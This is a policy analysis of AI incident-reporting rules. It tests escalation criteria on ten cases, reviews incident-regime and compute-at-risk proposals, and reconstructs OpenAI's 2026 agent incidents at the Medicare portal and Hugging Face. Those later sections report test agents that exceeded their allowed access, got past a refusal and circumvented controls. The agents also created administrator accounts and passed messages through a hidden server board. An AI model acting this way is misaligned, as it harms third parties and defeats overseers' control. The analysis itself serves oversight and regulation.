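In the espionage case, a group linked to the Chinese state built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to speed up spying on critical infrastructure in several countries. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. The case passes the first step because the AI did part of the work. It also passes the second, unless a government excludes national security matters. That exclusion would remove some of the incidents other states most need to hear about.

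The case then escalates at the third step, but Gomez and colleagues do not say which condition it met. None of their three examples fits well. Nobody built a weapon of mass destruction or stole Claude's weights, and the model was following the attackers' instructions rather than escaping from Anthropic.

An assessor who answered "no" at that point would then have to consider harm and spread. The targets were in several countries, which favours escalation, but the assessor might conclude that the campaign was contained because Anthropic had already stopped it. Two careful assessors could therefore reach different outcomes on one of the clearest cases in the set.

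The other case concerns Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers accessed an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which software uses in place of passwords. An exposed database is an ordinary security fault, so the assessor has to interpret "AI involvement" broadly for the case to pass the first step.

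The incident then meets no condition for immediate escalation. Because researchers found the fault, the case description lists no damage that would count as severe harm or need containing abroad. The team calls the incident a strong near miss, which makes it an alert at the eighth step. If criminals had found the database first and used the tokens in several countries, it might have escalated at the fifth or sixth step. The team varied every incident in this way, for example by changing the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, to find where the outcome would change.

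### The ten results

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-linked espionage using Claude Code | Escalate |
| Sexualised images of real people, including minors, made with the chatbot Grok | Escalate |
| Exposed Moltbook database | Alert |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate |
| Coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
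| Israeli military systems for choosing targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a future school shooter | Discard |
| Influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| Russian-linked websites that fed false stories into chatbots' training data | Escalate |

Five cases were escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. The two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so the five escalations provide fewer than five independent confirmations that the criteria work.

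The images and the psychological harm both escalated on severity, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. The outcome therefore depended on how the assessors combined different harms. Gomez and colleagues concede that putting deaths, distress and damage to democracy on one scale involves value judgements, and they warn that such a scale gives more weight to harms that are easy to count.

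The excluded cases show how much the result depends on the first two steps. The targeting systems were excluded because they were military. The shooting was excluded because the AI did not cause the attack, although OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged the shooter's violent conversations and a chance to detect the attack was missed.

The ricin case is more troubling. Indian authorities stopped the alleged plot before anyone was hurt, and nobody confirmed that AI had helped. The team wants a rule that triggers action on weapons threats before harm is certain, but the rule's first step excluded this one because AI's role was uncertain. A developer could exploit this by describing an AI's role as unconfirmed, and the people receiving the report would need the logs to show otherwise.

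### Four ways in which rules miss incidents

The test's main result is a list of four design faults in existing rules. Gomez and Machado's summary covers three, and a version of the paper adds the fourth.

The first fault is making the duty to report depend on confirmed harm. A developer may know that somebody has stolen its model's weights but not what the thief does with them. If the law requires a report only after the theft has hurt somebody, the developer may never know that it should report.

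Rules also miss harm when a screening unit applies them to one incident at a time. At the peak, users of Grok made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without coordinating. A single image would be unlikely to prompt a call to a foreign government, but that rate would produce about 160,000 a day. The unit would need a rule for grouping the images, and if they came from several companies' models, it would need data from all of them.

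The third fault is a threshold that nobody can test quickly. Under the EU AI Act, serious incidents include infringements of obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, but an engineer on duty at night cannot determine whether one has occurred. The team recommends agreeing beforehand on a measurable proxy for the legal category.

The fourth case concerns harm with no specific start date, so no single event starts a 15-day reporting period. OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers monitor such figures continuously and report a jump above the normal level, a sustained rise, or the crossing of a set limit. Without an agreed method for determining the normal level, each developer would choose its own.

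Even with these faults corrected, a unit that relies only on developers' reports would have missed the Russian campaigns, because the campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems for criteria to detect. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found them instead. In one audit, ten leading chatbots repeated the planted stories 33% of the time.

### Whether the team reads SB 53 correctly

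The paper names California's SB 53, alongside the EU AI Act, as a law that requires reports only after confirmed harm. This is true of three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident, but the fourth, deception of the developer, does not require harm. The paper therefore goes too far in saying that no binding AI framework requires reports of near misses, though California's exception is narrow.

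The criticism that incidents are judged separately is accurate, because SB 53 measures a catastrophe by a single incident. The criticism that thresholds are hard to test is aimed only at the EU, but it should also cover California. SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk" and undefined "loss of control" are no easier to apply at night than the EU's breach of fundamental rights.

The paper also cites section 1107 of the Labor Code for the reporting duty, but that section belongs to the whistleblower rules.

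The main point holds despite these slips. The espionage campaign, which the framework escalates immediately, would probably not have been reportable in California. It caused no known deaths or billion-dollar losses, and the attackers, not the model, used deception.

### What ten cases can show

Gomez and colleagues say that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might have judged them differently. The same people also wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and applied the criteria to them. No independent raters took part, and nobody had separately established which incidents deserved an international response, so the results give no error rate. By contrast, the test of the disease rules on past outbreaks relied on experts who had not seen the results of applying the rules.

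The assessors also worked from published accounts, which usually appear after the confusion has cleared. A unit would have to apply the criteria to a first report that may be wrong about the cause. The exercise was still good at exposing questions that are hard to answer even with good information.

In none of the ten cases did a model break out of its developer's own test, but the invented Company A case can fill that gap. If the model's escape from its practice system counts as evading the developer's control, the framework requires an international response over four cancelled orders. If it does not, the harm is trivial, and the case probably ends as an alert because other developers may be running tests with the same flaw. An alert seems sensible, but "evaded the control of its frontier developer" allows either reading, so this trigger needs a tighter definition before anyone relies on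 it.

### Reporting whatever weakens a safety claim

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes defining incidents separately for each model instead of using a common list. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", which argues, with evidence, that the model does not threaten national security. Any later event that weakens a claim in that document would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

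In Ortega's example, a developer admits that its model could help with a cyberattack but claims that its safeguards resist jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The developer then finds that somebody has used the model to write deceptive emails to staff at an electricity grid. Its claim now looks weaker, so it phones the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the grid before the attack.

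Twenty days after the report, the agency starts looking for the cause. It can demand the complete log of the attacker's exchanges with the model, and it finds a new jailbreak. It then orders every developer that had ignored this kind of email attack to add the attack to its case and run new tests before release. Nobody was harmed, so a rule based on harm would not have covered the incident.

Ortega's model is the regulation of nuclear power, aviation and laboratories, where companies must report failed safeguards as well as accidents. In 2024 an American nuclear plant reported that a secondary containment building had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

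A developer can reduce its reporting duty by claiming less. Ortega acknowledges this obvious weakness and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That would help, but broad claims would bring back the vagueness the design was meant to remove.

Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. Suppose a developer receives 100,000 harmful requests a month and claims that its safeguards stop 9,999 of every 10,000. Even if the claim is true, the developer should expect about ten failures a month. Under one reading, all ten are incidents. Under another, there is no incident until the number rises well above ten. An exact figure at least makes this argument possible, while a developer that writes "our safeguards are robust" has more room to deny that anything has changed.

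The proposal covers only publicly released models, so it excludes Company A's unreleased model. Ortega notes, however, that developers could in principle also write cases for internal use.

### Scoring the model before anything happens

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) starts from the model instead of the incident. It borrows from the Basel rules, which require banks to hold more capital when their assets are riskier. The paper's system has two layers and covers models that developers use internally.

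In the first layer, developers' own test teams, outside researchers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches and failures of safety training. A government coordinator would sort the reports and pass them to standing groups for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and theft or sabotage. The coordinator would also look for coincidences, such as the same jailbreak working at two companies within one reporting period. This is a practical form of the pattern rule that Gomez and colleagues want.

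The second layer decides how strictly a developer must guard each model. Its main measure is Effective Compute-at-Risk, an estimate of how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

score = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems and users, both scored from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it matches the most autonomous system in the industry, and 1 for reach if it matches the most widely deployed one.

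Mehta's hypothetical Model X took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It can use many tools and work on long tasks, so its autonomy score is 0.70. Only about 400 researchers use it, but other systems use the code it writes, so its reach score is 0.15.

3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵

The strictest tier in the example begins at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X appears to fall below it. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the coordinator can only place autonomy between 0.55 and 0.85 and reach between 0.10 and 0.25. Mehta uses the upper ends of these ranges, so a developer that hides information gets a worse score. For Model X, the result is about 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts it in the strictest tier.

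The table below tests how easily the result changes. The first three rows use Mehta's figures and the last two are variations on them.

| Inputs | Score (× 10²⁵) | Strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimates: autonomy 0.70, reach 0.15 | 3.15 | No |
| Upper ends: 0.85 and 0.25 | 6.4 | Yes |
| Lower ends: 0.55 and 0.10 | 1.65 | No |
| Upper ends argued down to 0.75 and 0.22 | 4.95 | No |
| Upper ends, but compute of 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.9 | No |

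The score varies almost fourfold without any change in the model. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, a 10% cut in any of them lowers the score by 10%, and cuts of about 12% in both autonomy and reach are enough to take the score out of the strictest tier. Compute is fairly easy to check against a cloud provider's records. Autonomy and reach are matters of judgement, and the developer has most of the information about them. The upper-end rule penalises developers that withhold information, but a developer that gives a detailed and convincing false account could narrow the range around the wrong number.

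The score can also fall because of another developer's release. If a rival released an agent that assessors rated 1.5 times as autonomous as the previous leader, Model X's upper value for autonomy would drop from 0.85 to about 0.57 and its score to 4.25 × 10²⁵. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the industry. But with a fixed tier boundary, Model X would leave the strictest tier even though it was as dangerous as before.

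Two other measures make escape harder. One counts hours of adversarial testing and gives less weight to testers who lack independence or full access to the model. Model X's testers worked 1,680 hours, but only 588 count after weighting, below the required 1,000. The developer could still make up the difference with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff, whose hours are weighted at 30%, unless the coordinator discounted repeated tests. The other rates how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure, on a scale from 0 to 1. Model X scores 0.62, and the example requires 0.75. Together, the three results would cut the model off from most outside systems and stop the developer from giving it to more users until an independent evaluation.

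Mehta calls gaming of these measures the design's most important structural weakness. Banks gamed their own risk estimates, and the Basel rules now stop a bank's internal figure from falling below 72.5% of a standard calculation. For AI, Mehta proposes standard tables for rating autonomy and reach, publication of both the developer's score and the standard one, and outside audits with penalties. Adding the same 72.5% floor would be too lenient in this example, because a developer with a standard score of 6.4 × 10²⁵ could report 4.6 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier.

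The calculation would also underrate a model like Company A's. A model confined to a practice system has almost no reach, so it would score close to zero even on the morning it escaped. Mehta would therefore set a minimum reach value for very capable models, and the size of that minimum would affect the score more than the rest of the calculation.

### Should the criteria be fixed in advance?

Fixed criteria save time when time is shortest. Ortega imagines a developer's staff discovering that somebody will use their model in an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. A rule based on whether this "could plausibly" cause grave harm is of little use if nobody on duty understands water systems. Chatham House warns that completely improvising emergency measures would probably take too long in an AI crisis.

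Fixed criteria also make equal treatment possible. Because there are only a few frontier developers, an official who decides each case afresh will know which company is involved, how many people it employs and perhaps whom its chief executive knows socially. If the rule requires any unauthorised entry into a foreign system to be reported to the affected country within a day, the official has less room to spare a favoured company, and an auditor can check later whether anyone did. Ortega's scheme is weaker here because two developers with identical incidents may have made different claims and so have to file different reports.

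The argument against fixed criteria is that they cover only the dangers their drafters had in mind. This is less of a problem for bank rules, which name a sum of money, than for rules on AI systems, which can acquire new abilities. Health officials also did better by departing from the disease criteria than they would have by applying them mechanically. But those outbreaks were hypothetical and the officials had no stake in them. Discretion is riskier when the host state's leading company is involved.

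Developers can also adapt to a known threshold. Mehta argues that a fixed threshold encourages companies to plan releases around it and that a changing one is harder to game. With AI reports, the temptation is mostly to word an incident so that it falls outside the criteria. For example, if developers must report when an agent reaches "a system outside the company", a developer may describe a contractor's server as its own.

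A moving threshold also has drawbacks, because a company cannot plan its monitoring for a rule it has not seen. As a compromise, Mehta proposes an index of how fast the industry's risk scores are rising. The regulator could depart from the index but would have to refer to it when publicly explaining its decision. Under Mehta's proposal, a dangerous test result could also trigger tighter controls immediately.

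A simpler compromise would let officials escalate a case that met none of the criteria, but not hold back one that met any of them. This would keep the protection against favouritism and let officials act on incidents the criteria didn't anticipate, but it would produce more false positives.

Every version of the criteria needs revision over time. Mehta would review the reporting categories at least once a year and add an emergency procedure for new dangers, such as agents that copy themselves out of a developer's control. NIST set a precedent by publishing general guidance on AI risk in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. Ortega's agency would revise the rules after individual incidents by ordering developers to amend their cases. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) likewise expects incident records to provide the evidence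 for refining "red lines", the limits that AI should never cross.

A yearly review may be too slow on its own, since Mehta assumes that AI capability can double within weeks or a few quarters. It also matters who can revise the criteria. California needs a new law to change its definition of an incident. An agency could act sooner, but it could also quietly relax a trigger under private pressure, so it should at least publish each change and its reasons.

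### Why a few dozen reports cannot set a threshold

An AI unit might receive only a few dozen reports a year, which may be too few to use as a basis for setting a threshold. Banks file millions of reports a year, so a unit that screens them could compare thousands of cases just above and just below a threshold.

Suppose it gets 40 reports in a year and four of them turn out to be truly dangerous. The criteria flagged all four. That sounds perfect, but criteria that catch only half of all dangerous cases would still catch four out of four about once in 16 tries:

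0.5⁴ = 0.0625

To be 95% confident that the criteria catch at least nine in ten dangerous cases, the unit would need to see them catch 29 in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. At four dangerous cases a year, that would take more than seven years, and by then nobody would still be using the models involved in the first cases.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If reports arrive independently at an average of three a month, a month with six or more will occur by chance about one time in twelve. A rule that raised an alarm whenever monthly reports reached twice the average would therefore produce about one false alarm a year. Real reports would be less regular, since one flawed test can produce several incidents at once. Gomez and colleagues, who propose watching for rises above a normal level, make the same point. They say that there are too few recorded incidents to establish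 what is normal, and that developers hold most of the detailed data on how people use their models.

The way reports are selected is a worse problem than their small number. If developers report only incidents that meet the criteria, the unit never learns about those that fell just short, so it cannot tell whether a lower threshold would have caught something important. Near misses and a random sample of events that developers decided not to report would add cases, but someone would still have to judge how dangerous each one was.

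Units could test part of this sooner with invented cases. A unit could give 30 written incidents to officials in several countries, have each official apply the criteria alone, and rewrite any question they answer differently. Gomez and colleagues recommend exercises with a range of participants, and Mehta proposes simulated thefts and breaches to measure how long officials take to sort a report and how many of the recommended fixes developers adopt. Such exercises can show whether people apply a threshold consistently and quickly, but not whether the threshold is set at the right level, because officials may all agree to discard the same dangerous case.

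## OpenAI's agents in 2026: what governments were told and when

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website and the systems of Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the Australian government 83 days after the website break-in. It told Hugging Face on the day it identified its own agents as the source, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in.

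### The Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its statistics portal gave researchers aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

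OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. (It was still 18 June in the United States, which explains why some accounts give that date. National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* gives 18 July, apparently by mistake.)

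According to OpenAI's later email, the agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or login details, or that it deleted anything.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, through an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, began checking the claim after the weekend, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute were among those who heard only after nine days.

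| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record | 54 days |
| From the internal record to the email | 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

OpenAI may have found the incident somewhat before 12 August, which would make the first period shorter and the second longer. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery could have shortened only the second period. If OpenAI had written within 72 hours of 12 August, the prime minister's office would still not have heard until about 66 days after the event, assuming the email took as long to reach it as it actually did.

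### OpenAI's explanation and the government's view of the harm

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had delayed contacting the affected organisations because "we wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had since concluded that it should give notice even when it has only partial information.

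The committee also asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon replied that staff had thought of the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. He said OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, and that this had let it alert the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

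Wanting to check the facts is reasonable, but it does not explain a month of silence very well. Services Australia needed only the name of the portal and a description of the flaw to start its own checks, and it confirmed the vulnerability within two working days of starting. The choice of mailbox caused less delay than OpenAI did, but a government contact point staffed at all hours, like the ones countries keep for disease outbreaks, would have removed much of the remaining wait.

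Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September, Australian time, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him as saying the company took "way too long" to inform the government. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the Medicare system itself had not been compromised. Albanese said no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

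The government made this first assessment with little evidence of its own. National Herald reports that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said officials had not clearly understood what the agent did until OpenAI briefed them two days earlier. Australia's signals intelligence agency had only just begun helping with a forensic investigation. In November, after a review, the government still described the privacy consequences as minor.

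Marles also said the agent's dealings with three other sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information. The documents tabled in November describe an unsuccessful attempt to get non-public data from the institute. That was hardly normal behaviour, though the agent may have obtained only public information there.

Kwon agreed at the hearing that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Only OpenAI had recognised the intrusion on Services Australia's server.

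### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the company's own dates for the second incident. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards disabled to measure the models' full abilities. It meant to keep the models off the internet. An internal research model carried out most of the break-in, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with more safeguards.

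The agents ran commands on 41 of the worker processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained some internal data and login details for its production systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and a large private file from one user's account. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve the test and had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
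|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI to an ExploitGym run, which on-call staff allow to continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds an administrator-level compromise of an internal server and takes the server offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
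| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face thus disclosed the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were involved. The alert of 19 July concerned a different intrusion, into OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating that intrusion, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that its agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face, which had been investigating the same attack, said it had already replaced two of those credentials and found the name of an OpenAI server.

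OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the Hugging Face incident in a post about how the two companies were working together. Its technical report describes contacts with Hugging Face, outside advisers and the maker of the software the agents exploited, but its account of the initial response does not mention a government. The European Commission heard about OpenAI's summer incidents before the public did. If those incidents include the one at Hugging Face, the Commission must have heard about it on 20 or 21 July, because OpenAI did not know of its role before then.

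### What the August reports could and could not see

In its technical report, which covers May to July, OpenAI acknowledges several missed chances and concedes that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. On 27 June, for example, responders saw that agents were using an internal server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but incident response leaders did not grasp the significance even after the server failed a week later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises the warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on.

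The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day. It focuses on how the agents worked together through their message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. Those dates include the attack but exclude the 27 June decision to let the test continue, the compromise OpenAI found on 5 July and the 19 July intrusion.

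Although their assignment was narrow, METR and Redwood gave readers an account of the agents' behaviour that didn't come from OpenAI's own staff. But OpenAI, the company under examination, chose the dates, and readers have to rely on its word for most of what it knew beforehand.

Neither report was about the Medicare incident. OpenAI had recorded it at least two weeks before it published its findings on Hugging Face, and did not write to Services Australia for another 15 days.

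In August, OpenAI also did not yet know how many incidents there had been. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company later told the Australian committee it was reviewing agent tests going back to November 2025. By early October it had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of cybersecurity incidents in which agents acted in unintended ways. Information Age reports that the review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. Two days of the review therefore cost more than the $618,000 that California's governor proposed for a year of AI incident work at Cal OES.

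### Would either incident have been reportable?

For both incidents, the table applies the three sets of rules from earlier sections: California's SB 53, the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, and the FRONTIER Act as if it had been in force. Deadlines are counted from 12 August for the Medicare incident and 20 July for the Hugging Face incident.

| Incident and rules | Reportable? | Report due by | Who decides | Facts in doubt | Law in doubt |
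|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare, California | Probably not | 27 August | OpenAI first, then state officials | Whether the agent deceived OpenAI; when OpenAI found out | The meaning of "materially increased catastrophic risk" |
| Medicare, EU | Probably not | 17 August if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI first, then the AI Office | Whether the access did any real harm; when OpenAI found out | Whether an unreleased model or harm in Australia counts |
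| Medicare, FRONTIER Act | Possibly | 15 August | OpenAI first, then the Under Secretary | Whether OpenAI could have stopped the agent; when OpenAI found out | The meaning of "loss of control" |
| Hugging Face, California | No, according to state officials | 4 August | OpenAI first, then state officials | Whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only got past its controls | The same wording, and whether the exception for deception tests applies |
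| Hugging Face, EU | Probably | 25 July if it was a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI first, then the AI Office | How much damage Hugging Face suffered | Whether a break-in counts without one of the Act's listed harms; how far testing is exempt |
| Hugging Face, FRONTIER Act | Probably | 23 July | OpenAI first, then the Under Secretary | When OpenAI knew enough to report | The meaning of "loss of control" |

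Every row also assumes that the models were large enough for the rules to apply. OpenAI describes its research model only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and The Straits Times describes the Medicare model only as unreleased.

Whether either incident met California's threshold depends on deception, because neither injured anyone or came close to $1 billion in damage. In the Hugging Face case, a lawyer might argue that OpenAI's models deceptively evaded the developer's controls by creating 22 administrator accounts on OpenAI's systems, which its responders removed. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply, since ExploitGym measures hacking ability. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and California officials concluded that the break-in did not meet their threshold.

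The case that EU law required a report is stronger for the Hugging Face incident than for the Medicare one, partly because the Hugging Face incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells. OpenAI can argue that the Act exempts a research model it never intended to release, but that argument is weaker for a commercial model, even though the agents ran in a test configuration with fewer safeguards. The agents copied private data and forced Hugging Face to replace credentials, but it is still unclear whether this amounts to "serious" damage.

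Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had trouble denying a loss of control at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models "circumvented controls" and took actions misaligned with their tasks' goals. The Medicare agent is harder to classify, because OpenAI had let it use the internet and it was still pursuing the question it had been given. But it went past a refusal in doing so, and a broad definition of loss of control would cover that.

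None of the deadlines that run from 20 July would have led to an earlier warning for Hugging Face. OpenAI told the company that day and the public the next day, before even the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline.

An earlier starting date would have mattered much more. By 5 July, OpenAI had traced suspicious activity to its agents and found that somebody had taken over an internal server. If it had recognised this as a loss of control, the FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. An official who read that report might have asked why tests had resumed on 7 July. OpenAI could have replied that it did not yet understand what the agents were doing, and the official would have needed OpenAI's alerts and internal messages to dispute that.

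In the Medicare case, a report under the FRONTIER Act would have reached the US Commerce Department 26 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, but the department would not have had to pass it to the Australian government.

### Australia's plan for mandatory notification

No Australian rule required OpenAI to report the Medicare incident as an AI incident. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies can decide whether to disclose such cases. OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

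The government also commissioned a Rapid Review, led by the prime minister's department. On 10 November the government released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. One is to consider a duty to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents within a fixed time, though accepting the recommendation does not create that duty. Another is to consider criminal penalties for gross breaches of the rules, and a separate offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

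The review also addressed the government's own slowness. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an AI-assisted rewrite of press reports, says that agencies will get clearer instructions on when to escalate a vulnerability. It also says that federal police had not opened an investigation into OpenAI because nobody had formally reported a crime.

On the day it released the recommendations, the government announced that it would legislate to create a regulator of frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six planned obligations. Companies would have to keep security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents "rapidly", publish safety frameworks, and adapt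 as standards change. The regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. Legislation is due in 2027.

This would be close to a national screening unit, and it would cover development, when both of OpenAI's incidents happened. The announcement leaves most of the details open. It does not define a frontier AI company, a serious risk or a notifiable incident, and Piper Alderman notes that the test for companies could rest on training compute, capability, revenue or something else. It also does not specify how many hours or days "rapidly" means, what the penalties would be, or whether directors would be personally liable.

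The definition of an incident will decide whether the law covers the Medicare breach that prompted it. Australian ministers describe the breach as minor, with no personal data taken, so a rule based on serious harm or lost personal information would not cover it. The review's reference to misaligned behaviour suggests a wider rule, but the regulator would then have to say which misbehaviour is too trivial to report.

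The government has also not decided how far to protect companies that report. In October, the parliamentary committee advised it to expand limited-use protections, but the November announcement does not mention them. Recommendation 4 of the Rapid Review, which the government accepted, calls for exploring similar protections for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities.

Existing limited-use protection, as Piper Alderman describes it, applies to information that a company discloses voluntarily. Once notification is compulsory, lawmakers will have to decide whether mandatory reports get the same protection. The proposed offence of failing to prevent harm makes this more pressing, because an honest first report on something like the Medicare breach would state which safeguards were missing, and a prosecutor would need to prove much the same thing.

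## When the developer being screened holds the evidence

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows of. The state says its subpoenas produced public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The allegations are unproven, and a court would need OpenAI's own records to test them.

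### Three roles in one company

Airlines, banks and AI developers all report from their own records. The table compares how much each report can hurt its filer and what the receiving office can find out without the filer's help.

| System | Who reports | Who is screened | Who holds the data | What the receiver can check for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | Airline | Passenger | Airline | Police databases and identity details from travel documents |
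| Suspicious transactions | Bank | Customer | Bank | Other banks' reports and, in many countries, company, police and tax records |
| Disease outbreaks | Host state | Host state's outbreak | Host state's hospitals and laboratories | News reports and cases that other countries notice |
| AI in California | Developer | The same developer and its models | The same developer | Published safety documents, press reports and tips from the public |
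| AI in the EU | Developer | The same developer and its models | The same developer | The above, plus documents it can demand and models it can test |

When the hypothetical Company A reports its model's four stray orders, it gives the state evidence about its own product, test and monitoring. By contrast, an airline loses nothing when police arrest a smuggler, and although a bank's report may expose the bank's poor checks, the main suspect is the customer.

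Nuclear plants and governments facing disease outbreaks also report on themselves, but an outbreak is harder to hide than a failed AI test.

### What the developer decides before anyone else sees a report

Company A applies the legal definition of an incident before any official does. If it concludes that four cancelled orders are not a "loss of control", the unit never gets to review the case. Reported totals also depend on such judgements. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unintended agent activity, while the complaint mentions more than 80 losses of control. These totals could both be right, since one incident can affect several organisations and some incidents may not count as a loss of control. But the state cannot reconcile them without a full list of incidents.

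The developer also has a lot of control over when a deadline starts. Suppose an automated alert flags Company A's orders on 3 March, an engineer reads it on 10 March, and the safety team concludes on 24 March that the model left its test. Under California's 15-day rule, the report is due on 18 March, 25 March or 8 April, depending on which date counts as discovery. The FRONTIER Act would start the deadline once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. That would make 24 March harder to defend as the start date, but an official would need the company's internal messages to argue for an earlier one.

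A company that doesn't test whether its models hide their actions will have no results to report. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* therefore recommends that government teams both test models and inspect how companies work. Testing can reveal that a model has passed a danger threshold and the developer hasn't responded, and inspections can show whether it skipped a test.

The records a company keeps limit what anyone can establish later. If Company A deletes detailed logs after 30 days and notices the orders after 60, even an honest investigation may have only the supplier's account.

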